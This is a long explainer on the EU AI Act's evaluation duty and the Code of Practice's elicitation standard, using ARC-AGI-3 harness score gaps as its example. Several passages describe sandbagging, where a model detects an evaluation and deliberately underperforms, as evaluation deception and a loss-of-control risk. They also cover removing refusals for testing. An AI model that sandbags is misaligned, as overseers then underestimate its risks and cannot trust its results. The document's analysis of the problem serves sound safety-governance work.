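# Elicitation duties for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

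## What elicitation is and whom the EU rules bind

Elicitation is technical work to bring out the capabilities and tendencies that people could likely get an AI model to show, so that testers can measure them. The EU AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns that requirement into an explicit standard for elicitation. The standard exists because a company that tests its model badly may conclude, in good faith, that a dangerous model is harmless.

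### What a test score measures

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until someone runs it. A tester has to write a prompt and decide which tools the model may use (such as a web browser or a command line), how many attempts it gets, and how much computing power it may use while answering (test-time compute). For longer tasks, the tester also needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. The score depends on this setup as well as the model, so changing any part of the setup can change the score even if the weights stay the same.

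*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to external tools, several answers from which the tester picks the best, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. It also warns that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks.

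The number of attempts is the simplest example of how much the conditions matter. If a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can recognise a working answer, for instance by checking whether a piece of malicious code runs, needs only one success.

A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. Solving a task shows that the model can do it, unless the answer leaked into its training data, but a failure may be due to a weak model or a weak test. Each result is a lower bound on what the model could do under better conditions. The only way to tell a weak model from a weak test is to improve the test and see whether the score rises. Even if the score stops rising, a better test that the testers haven't thought of might still raise it.

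### The ARC-AGI-3 case

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, including any scaffold the model gets. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark, consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal.

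ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations into a shorter form so that earlier work stays usable. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, and the last column here gives the difference in percentage points:

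| Reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.7% | 35.2% | 61.5 |
| low | 98.0% | 17.5% | 80.5 |
| medium | 98.4% | 38.6% | 59.8 |
| high | 99.9% | 54.8% | 45.1 |
| extra high | 98.4% | 59.3% | 39.1 |
| maximum | 98.6% | 62.7% | 35.9 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, but this barely inflates the adapter's lead, which is still 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort. More reasoning did not make up for the Standard harness's missing memory. As The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the adapter run with reasoning effort set to none beat the best Standard run by 34 points. The adapter also cost less at every effort level (about $17,000 against $26,000 at maximum effort), so a large budget does not prove that a model was elicited well.

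OpenAI had already explained the mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the poor result to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own products, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra are consistent with its explanation. The effect is also not limited to OpenAI's models. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, previously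 at 30.2%, cleared every level.

Sol's result also shows that both explanations of a low score can be true at once. The harness accounted for a good part of the shortfall, but 38.3% is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. The rest of the gap may come from the model or from another setting that nobody tried.

ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Standard harness, a common, minimal interface, is reasonable for that purpose. The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is therefore 62.7% against 7.8%. A risk assessor, however, wants to know what people could do with this model once they have it. The adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call, and OpenAI says that it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The lower figure would therefore have been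 seriously misleading for a risk assessment.

The case is limited as evidence about safety testing. The tasks were harmless puzzle games, and the 36-point gap cannot be used to correct scores on tests of, say, virology or hacking skills. The gap came from how memory was handled, so it does not show how much a model's refusals or deliberate underperformance would distort a result.

### How tests come to show too little

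Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that shows less than it can do, so that its risk is underestimated. Treating Astra's Standard score as a measure of its full ability would have been under-elicitation. Bugs in the test software, too little time and too few attempts have the same effect. All of these errors favor a company that wants to release the model, because they make it look less risky than it is.

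Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability when tested. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, gives sandbagging as the example of deception during evaluations, and the glossary describes a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs. A better scaffold may not help much against this, because the model has the ability but does not use it.

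Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. It changes the model's weights, which a prompt or scaffold does not. Testers can use it to teach a model the form of a task or to train away its tendency to refuse one. They can also use it to imitate an attacker who can retrain the model, as anyone with the hardware can once a company has released the weights.

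A helpful-only model is a version of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. An ordinary commercial model asked for a step in making a nerve agent will probably refuse, and an automatic scorer then records a failure even if the model could have answered correctly. Someone who later bypasses the refusal gets the answer. Testing the helpful-only version shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and the Code provides for evaluators to have access to such a version where one exists.

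### Whom the Act binds

The AI Act places the duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. ARC Prize therefore has no duties under the Act for running a benchmark. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, making a model available in the EU for the first time almost always counts as placing it on the market, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most companies that adapt models for their own customers use far less, so the duty to evaluate remains with the original developer.

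The rules on models cover general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. A model can still meet both criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them.

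Only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them for that risk. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must amend the threshold when technical developments make that necessary. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from the duties for this class.

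A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and it can then contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. Elicitation already matters here, because the provider is likely to cite benchmark scores, and a weak test produces low scores that support its argument.

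It is uncertain how many companies the 10^25 threshold covers. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed about 5 to 15 providers. In their July 2025 statement, they warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

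### The Code, its signatories and the four risks

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, as Mondaq reported in *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Code of Practice is providers' main tool for showing the AI Office that they comply. Independent experts wrote it in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the elicitation standard, concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

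A signatory is a provider that has signed the Code or the chapter in question. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Companies with no systemic-risk model may also sign that chapter, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the elicitation standard covers. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that refuses to sign must still demonstrate compliance with the Act by other adequate means, and the Commission assesses whether they suffice.

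Signatories must look for many kinds of systemic risk, but they must always assess four. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by helping people who could not otherwise build such a weapon. The second is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

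Elicitation differs somewhat by risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the tester mostly asks what a skilled and determined person could extract from the model. For loss of control, the model's own tendencies also matter, and the Code lists deception as a possible source of that risk. Sandbagging therefore makes the test results less reliable and is itself evidence of loss-of-control risk.

### Timeline

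- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act entered into force, with most of its duties to follow in stages.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission published the Code of Practice.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply. For the first year the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers took effect, including the power to fine. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left this date standing, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) makes clear.
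- **2 August 2027:** Providers must have brought models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have the extra time, until the last date, because they were already on the market. The chairs named these three in July 2025 as examples of the systemic-risk class. A model that first reached the EU market in September 2026 gets no extra time.

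## The evaluation duty in the AI Act of 2024

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 did not require anyone to evaluate a general-purpose model. It sorted AI systems into risk classes by their intended use, and a model that can write poems, software and chemistry answers has no single intended use. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI once the Commission had worked out the details. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for "foundation models", a common name at the time for large models that others build on. Developers would have had to test these models with methods such as model evaluation and involve independent experts.

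In an informal paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed untested binding rules and proposed codes of conduct that European standards could later complement. Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a compromise in closed negotiations the following month. It kept a binding duty to evaluate, but only for the most capable models, and let companies use codes of practice to show that they comply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the separate rules for general-purpose models came late in the negotiations. The negotiators published no record of these talks, so lawyers have little besides the text to help them interpret the duty.

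### The wording of Article 55

Article 55(1)(a) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing and aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

The Act does not define "model evaluation", but the phrase refers to the model rather than to a finished product such as a chatbot. Under Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) This distinction gives providers a weak argument that they may test a model without web browsers, command lines and scaffolds, because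 these belong to the system. The argument is weak because nobody can run a model without some software around it, and because the Act elsewhere treats tools as relevant to capability. Under Annex XIII, the criteria by which the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk include evaluations of its capabilities that take into account its autonomy and the tools it has access to.

A protocol is a written procedure that sets out which tasks the model gets in a test, under which settings, and how the testers score the answers. "Standardised" could mean that a formal standards body has adopted the protocol, that testers across the field commonly use it, or only that one company applies it in the same way to every model. The first meaning is unlikely, because Article 55(2) uses a separate term, "harmonised standard", for what the standards bodies produce. Article 55(2) also provides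 for the period before such a standard exists, and the drafters are unlikely to have made the duty depend on something they expected to be missing.

The Act doesn't define "state of the art" for the evaluation duty, although the Code later defined it as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" for high-risk systems, while Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". This suggests that providers of the most capable models can't wait until everyone has accepted a better test before using it. The difference in wording is weak evidence on its own, because the two chapters have different origins and the negotiators wrote the one on general-purpose models in a hurry.

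*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) notes that neither the Act nor the Code specifies which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when expectations should rise. It argues that the state of the art should be established through scientific discussion among scholars, civil society and independent experts, not by the practice of providers alone. It derives three criteria from EU legal precedent: a method must be technically feasible, its effectiveness must justify its burden, and outsiders must be able to scrutinise it. If it is right, an elicitation technique could become part of the duty before any provider had adopted it, which would matter because a handful of companies could otherwise set the standard for themselves.

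Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and Annex XI gives red teaming as an example. It only partly overlaps with elicitation. A red team that gets past a model's refusals has shown that someone can obtain an answer about, say, growing a pathogen, but it may have learned little about how good the answer would be if the model had search tools and fifty attempts. Testers can also measure the ability of a helpful-only model without attacking any safeguard. Article 55 makes adversarial testing one part of the evaluation, so red teaming alone does not fulfil the duty.

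Recital 114 makes it fairly clear that the words about identifying and mitigating systemic risks describe the whole evaluation, although grammatically they could apply to adversarial testing only. The recital first states the aim of identifying and mitigating these risks, then requires the "necessary" model evaluations to achieve it. Providers should carry out these evaluations especially before the model first reaches the market, through internal or independent external testing as appropriate.

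Article 55(1)(b) adds a duty to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that stem from the model's development, release or use. The evaluation supplies much of the evidence for this assessment. Under recital 114, providers should also assess risks continuously throughout the model's life, so testing before release is not enough. If somebody publishes a scaffold a year after release that doubles the model's score on hacking tasks, the provider has to take this into account.

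### What the provider must document

Annex XI, Section 2, lists what providers of these models must add to their technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. They must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. They may base this on publicly available protocols and tools or on other methodologies. Where applicable, they must also describe how they organised internal or external adversarial testing, how they adapted the model, for example by fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

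These last two items help in judging how well a provider elicited its model, since they could reveal whether the testers used a fine-tuned version or a particular scaffold. The Annex does not mention the number of attempts, the test-time compute or the time testers spent improving their prompts. A "detailed description" of an evaluation strategy ought to include these details, because nobody can interpret a low score without them. Still, a provider could report only a benchmark, a metric and a result, and claim to have met the requirement.

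It is also unclear whether the Annex requires the provider to identify limitations of the model alone or of the evaluation too. On the first reading, the provider only has to say what the model does badly. On the second, it also has to disclose why its test may have understated what the model can do. The second reading would serve the purpose of Article 55 better, but the text doesn't require it.

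### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a provider that meets the standard complies with its legal duties, to the extent that the standard covers those duties. This presumption of conformity also applies to general-purpose models.

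As of October 2026, no harmonised standard covers the evaluation duty, and the Commission does not appear to have requested one. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to request further standards, but only for high-risk systems, and leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which, like harmonised standards, give a presumption of conformity, but only after it has requested a standard and not received a suitable one.

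The Omnibus also makes it harder to argue that the evaluation duty must wait for a standard. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the late arrival of standards as a reason. It left the duties for general-purpose models in force, although they had no standard either.

Some protocols are standardised in a looser sense. Many benchmarks have fixed tasks and scoring rules, and the British AI Security Institute has published a protocol for elicitation experiments, though it is only guidance from one government institute outside the EU. A benchmark may also standardise the wrong thing for a risk assessment. For example, ARC Prize's Standard harness is standardised, but it greatly understated what GPT-6 Astra could do.

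Until better protocols appear, the duty most plausibly requires a provider to use the best ones available for each risk and, where none is adequate, to write its own, apply it consistently and record it well enough for others to check the result. Annex XI's reference to other methodologies supports this reading, since it would be pointless if providers could use only established protocols. Providers therefore have a good deal of discretion, but a poor test does not satisfy the duty just because no standard exists.

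### The legal effect of following the Code

Article 55(2) offers providers three ways to show that they meet the duties in paragraph 1:

| Way of showing compliance | Legal effect | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty | No such standard |
| Code of practice | Evidence of compliance, without a presumption | The Code of July 2025 |
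| Other adequate means | The Commission assesses whether they suffice | Available to any provider |

The European Parliament and Council state in recital 41 of the Omnibus that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although lawyers and companies sometimes treat the Code as if it gave one. A provider that has followed a harmonised standard can rely on that fact to show compliance, and the authority must find a reason to doubt it. A provider that has followed the Code has good evidence in its favour, and the Commission has promised signatories more trust, but the Commission can still conclude in a particular case that the evaluation fell short of Article 55.

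It was also unclear what Article 55(2) meant by an "approved" code, because the original Article 56(6) contained two procedures that might have counted as approval. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had to assess whether a code was adequate. The Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that it takes with a committee of member states, and so give it "general validity" within the EU. The Commission and the Board completed the adequacy assessment of the July 2025 Code on 1 August 2025, but the Commission had not issued an implementing act. A strict reader could therefore doubt whether the Code had any legal effect.

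The Omnibus largely removed this doubt. Since 27 July 2026 the Commission has assessed codes itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and it can no longer approve them by implementing act. Recital 41 confirms that providers can rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. However, the recital cites Article 54(2), on the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2). Article 55(2) also still uses the word "approved", although Article 56(6) no longer contains a procedure of that name.

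This change affects companies that have not signed. Nobody had settled what "general validity" would mean, but on one reading it would have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that refused to sign. The Commission can no longer extend the Code's elicitation standard to non-signatories such as Meta in this way. Article 56(9) still allows it to adopt its own common rules if a code proves inadequate, but it has assessed the present Code as adequate and would first have to reverse that assessment.

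The Code is voluntary, so a provider that departs from it does not automatically break the law, and the Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the Act. The Code's elicitation standard therefore has legal force only to the extent that Article 55 itself requires elicitation, a word the Article does not use.

### Whether Article 55 requires elicitation

No court has ruled on this. Many of the Act's most important provisions on general-purpose models have more than one reasonable interpretation, as Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on them, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). Article 55(1)(a) is a good example.

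The argument that the evaluation duty implies elicitation starts from the duty's purpose, which is to identify systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a provider has to find out what its model can do to identify such a risk. Suppose a provider regards a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous, and its model scores 20% in a bare setup and 70% with a good scaffold. If the provider runs only the bare setup, it may follow its protocol exactly and document every step, and still miss the risk that the law requires it to identify.

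The definition also implies a comparison with the most advanced models. If other companies recorded the capabilities of their best models using tools, long reasoning and many attempts, a provider that tests its own model without these aids can't tell whether its model matches theirs.

Recital 110 strengthens the argument because it lists conditions of misuse, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors on which systemic risks depend. These are largely the conditions that testers vary when they elicit a model's capabilities. A provider that tested its model only without tools and with its refusals intact would have left out several factors that the legislators expressly linked to the risk.

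However, the purpose of the Article does not determine how far a provider must go. Any test can be improved, and no provider could find everything that a model could ever do. The legislators seem to have accepted this, since according to recital 111 people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, when others have used it. A provider can also reduce a risk without measuring it precisely, by assuming that a model is dangerous and protecting it accordingly. That could satisfy much of the duty to mitigate in Article 55(1)(b), but the provider would still have to evaluate the model under Article 55(1)(a).

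A provider that favours a narrower reading would start with legal certainty: companies must know in advance what the law requires, especially when they face fines. They can apply a rule such as "follow an established protocol", but "bring out what the model can do" has no obvious stopping point. The provider could add that legislators can describe misuse in detail when they want to. In July 2026 they banned certain AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, and specified that the ban covers results that are foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. They added nothing comparable to Article 55, although the Code's elicitation standard was by then a year old.

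The second point is weak, because the Omnibus made selected changes to simplify the Act, and its silence about Article 55 shows little about what the legislators meant in 2024. Legal certainty is a better objection, but EU law often imposes open-ended duties on professionals. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has required companies to take account of the state of the art when they secure personal data, and they too can be fined. Legal certainty does suggest that a provider should not be held responsible for not using a technique that it could not have known about or used at the time. The feasibility criterion that Eder and colleagues propose would have much the same effect.

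Proportionality, the principle that a burden should not exceed what its aim requires, also supports a limit. Skilled testers and computing power are expensive, and recital 109 says a provider's duties should be proportionate to the type of provider. But Article 56(2) also ties the measures in a code to the severity and probability of the risk. A small developer may therefore have a claim to lighter treatment for a remote or modest risk, but a much weaker claim if its model might help somebody build a biological weapon. Better elicitation also does not always cost more, since Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 came from the cheaper of the two harnesses.

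The word "standardised" is the strongest textual support for the narrower reading, because it suggests treating all models alike, whereas elicitation often involves adapting a test to a particular model. A protocol can reduce this conflict by standardising the search for good conditions instead of the conditions themselves. It might require testers to try several scaffolds, increase the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and report every setting. Two models could then end up with different scaffolds under the same protocol. Also, if "standardised" covered only protocols on which the field had already agreed, providers would have almost nothing to follow for the most serious risks, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that has applied since August 2025.

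Article 55 probably requires elicitation, or at least a reasonable effort with available methods suited to the risk. The arguments for the narrower reading mostly limit how much effort is required. Under either reading, a provider that tested a model without the tools it offers its own customers would struggle to defend the result. It is much less certain whether a provider must also fine-tune a model to imitate a well-funded attacker, or spend another month on a scaffold when scores are still rising, and the text of the Act does not settle either question.

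## The drafts of the Code and the disputes over them, November 2024 to August 2025

Article 55 doesn't specify how hard a provider must try to bring out what its model can do. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice had to decide that, and they published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Few people openly opposed their wording on elicitation. Companies and their critics argued mostly about the surrounding rules, such as whether outsiders must test a model before release and which risks the tests must cover.

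### How the drafting worked

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Working Group 2 dealt with assessing systemic risk, and therefore with elicitation. Matthias Samwald chaired it, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part in the wider process, mainly by commenting on drafts.

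Participants had little time to respond to the drafts. The first came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave participants two weeks to comment, and its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave them until 15 January, just under four weeks that included Christmas. In the second draft's opening statement, the chairs called the text a work in progress and noted the short time they had had to deal with the feedback. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, with 19 days for comments. The Act had called for a finished Code by 2 May, but the Commission published it ten weeks late.

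The first draft of the Code proposed external testing for large-scale models. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported that the draft also had strict requirements for models with systemic risk, including notifying the EU two weeks before training began. Providers would also have had to write a "Safety and Security Framework" setting out how they would manage these risks, and the final Code kept this framework.

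The second draft contained key performance indicators, which are measurable signs that a signatory has carried out a measure. The indicator for elicitation was based on the engineering hours a provider spent on it. The elicitation measure also covered computing budgets and testers' access to the model. By March 2025 the chairs had removed all the indicators and moved the rules on computing power and access elsewhere, as they explained in notes to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

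### The third draft's elicitation measure

Measure II.4.6 of the third draft applied to every model evaluation, internal or external. It required a "state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" that was appropriate and proportionate to the risk. Testers had to bring out the upper limit of the model's current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities, tendencies and effects. They also had to minimise under-elicitation and the risk that the model would deceive them during the test. If a risk scenario involved misuse, their elicitation had to match what the misusers could realistically achieve.

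The duty to find the upper limit and the duty to match realistic misusers can conflict. Suppose a small extremist group wants help with growing a pathogen, but none of its members can fine-tune a model. Testers would need good prompts and ordinary tools to match this group, but they would also have to fine-tune the model to find the upper limit. The chairs noted that some misusers might be unable to elicit a model fully, and said they had stressed proportionality with such actors in mind. But the measure joined its aims with "and", so read literally, it required testers to look for the upper limit anyway.

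The final Code dropped the phrase about the upper limit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the adopted standard as requiring "at least state-of-the-art" methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception, and that match both potential misusers and the expected use of the model. The change helped providers, because no test can establish an upper limit and a critic could have used the phrase against almost any evaluation. The duty to minimise under-elicitation has a similar aim, but a provider can meet it with good methods and enough effort.

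In a note that they expected to turn into a recital, the chairs listed ways to elicit a model's capabilities. The list included fine-tuning, prompts, scaffolds, helpful-only models, base models, ensembles of several models, and scratchpads, where a model writes out intermediate steps. (A base model has gone through its initial training, but its developer hasn't yet taught it to follow instructions or refuse requests.) The methods were examples that a provider could adapt to the risk and the model.

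The third draft was also the first to require providers to protect a model more strictly where elicitation increased its risk. Testers who remove a model's refusals and improve its hacking skills make it more dangerous than the product they set out to test. If somebody steals the modified model, or if it acts harmfully during the test, the evaluation itself causes harm.

### Time, computing power and the margin for error

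Under Measure II.4.11, internal and external evaluation teams were to have adequate resources to meet the elicitation standard. These included enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineers who could inspect the results for software bugs or refusals that had artificially lowered a score. Access could include fine-tuning, the model's written reasoning, a version without safeguards, and tools such as a browser. In some cases it could extend to the weights, although the provider was to grant only the lowest level of access that still allowed a rigorous test.

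The time allowed had to fit the risk, the method and the stability of the model. As an example, the chairs wrote that at least 20 business days could indicate that a team had enough time for most risks and methods. This was one of the few numbers left in the evaluation rules. Although it was only an indication, outside testers could have cited it if a provider handed over a model a week before launch, and the provider would have had to explain why a week was enough.

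Measure II.4.12 required providers to leave a safety margin between the risk they measured and the risk they considered acceptable. The margin had to reflect possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and likely improvements to the model after release. For example, a provider that regards a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous might set its limit at 35%. The chairs admitted that the practice was still developing, and allowed qualitative margins where a provider could not justify a number.

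They also tried to save providers unnecessary work. If a simple but rigorous test showed beyond reasonable doubt that a model was too weak to pose a given level of risk, the provider did not have to run a more sophisticated one. The final Code made this a general principle. According to a recital in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

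This exception is sensible for a model that cannot answer basic chemistry questions however the tester asks them. It is harder to apply near a danger threshold, where a model may score low because the test was too simple. The provider would then need better elicitation to find out whether it was allowed to skip that elicitation. The word "conclusively" should keep the exception narrow if the AI Office reads it literally.

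### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | From the second to the third draft | From the third draft to the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Level of elicitation | More stress on proportionality to the risk | "At least" state of the art; no upper limit to find |
| Actor or use to match | Allowance for misusers who cannot fully elicit a model | Expected use joins misusers in the elicitation standard |
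| Meaning of "state of the art" | New glossary entry, based on industry consensus or AI Office guidance | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
| Performance indicators | Removed, including the one on engineering hours | Not restored |
| Testers' resources | Separate, longer measure; 20 business days as an example | Still a separate set of requirements |
| Outside testing before release | Grace period until November 2025; clearer exemptions | Still the rule, with exceptions |
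| Publication of reports | Required in redacted form, then only where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |

The new definition of "state of the art" may have been the most important late change for elicitation, although it got little attention. Under the third draft, a method was state of the art if the relevant industry consensus reasonably held that it was, or if AI Office guidance confirmed it. A handful of companies could therefore have met the standard by agreeing on a modest level of effort. The final glossary calls the methods that providers accept as best "best practice", and defines the state of the art as going beyond them.

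The change also had a drawback for regulators. The third draft would have let the AI Office list evaluation methods as insufficient, and any listed method would automatically have fallen short. The final definition sounds more demanding but leaves more room for argument about what counts as the forefront, and the Code has no rule for settling such arguments, as Eder and colleagues noted.

### Disputes about elicitation itself

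Only two disputes directly concerned elicitation, one about measuring effort in hours and the other about testing models with the software people use around them.

Two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register detail one provider's objections. The register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), identifies Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, as the company that filed them. The subsidiary sent one to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025 and the other on 8 April, each after the deadline for comments on the draft concerned. The ministry was a sensible recipient because member states sit on the AI Board, which later helped assess the Code.

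In its February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft opposed any commitment to a fixed percentage of engineering hours. It argued that such a rule would lock in current ways of assessing risk and give providers less reason to develop better techniques or automate work such as red teaming. Microsoft didn't specify which measure it meant. The second draft had an hours-based indicator for elicitation and a percentage-based one for exploratory research, so Microsoft may have been objecting to either or both.

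The chairs wrote that they dropped the hours indicator because it seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". For most of the other indicators, the reason they gave was "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a target while missing its purpose. They added that some participants had read the indicators as compulsory, which the chairs had never intended.

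Hours worked would have been a poor measure of elicitation. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by enabling two settings, while another team could spend months on a scaffold that adds nothing. A provider could also have met a quota by assigning inexperienced staff. Still, an hours figure is easy to check, and a very low one would have been a warning sign. The chairs could have asked providers to report their hours without setting a target. Instead, they required providers to document and explain the elicitation work behind each evaluation, with no exemption for small companies. The final text favours the providers on the indicators because it sets no minimum amount of effort.

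This flexibility soon drew complaints from industry too. When the final Code appeared, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, called it simpler than the early drafts and closer to the Act, but criticised its testing duties as very extensive and vaguely worded. That criticism fits the elicitation standard well, since "at least state of the art" gives an engineer much less guidance than a number would. But a number would have brought back the problems that led the chairs to remove the indicators, and Bitkom's complaint came too late to change the text.

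The other dispute was about whether a provider must test more than the bare model. Under Measure II.4.7 of the third draft, a provider that planned to build its model into its own product had to take that product into account, for instance by using the same kind of scaffold or tools in its tests. Microsoft had already objected in February to evaluating models for future deployment scenarios. It repeated the point in April, in Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), where it argued that the Act regulates systems separately and that the Code should leave them alone. (The amendment it proposed on this point would have deleted Measure II.11.1, which is about outside testing. Microsoft probably meant II.4.7.)

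Microsoft's point about responsibility was fair, because a model provider cannot foresee every product its customers will build, and the Act puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems. The chairs had already partly given way, as the third draft no longer obliged providers to collect information from customers through licences. But a provider knows which tools it offers itself. If it could leave them out of its tests, it could report a score for a model that nobody would use in that form.

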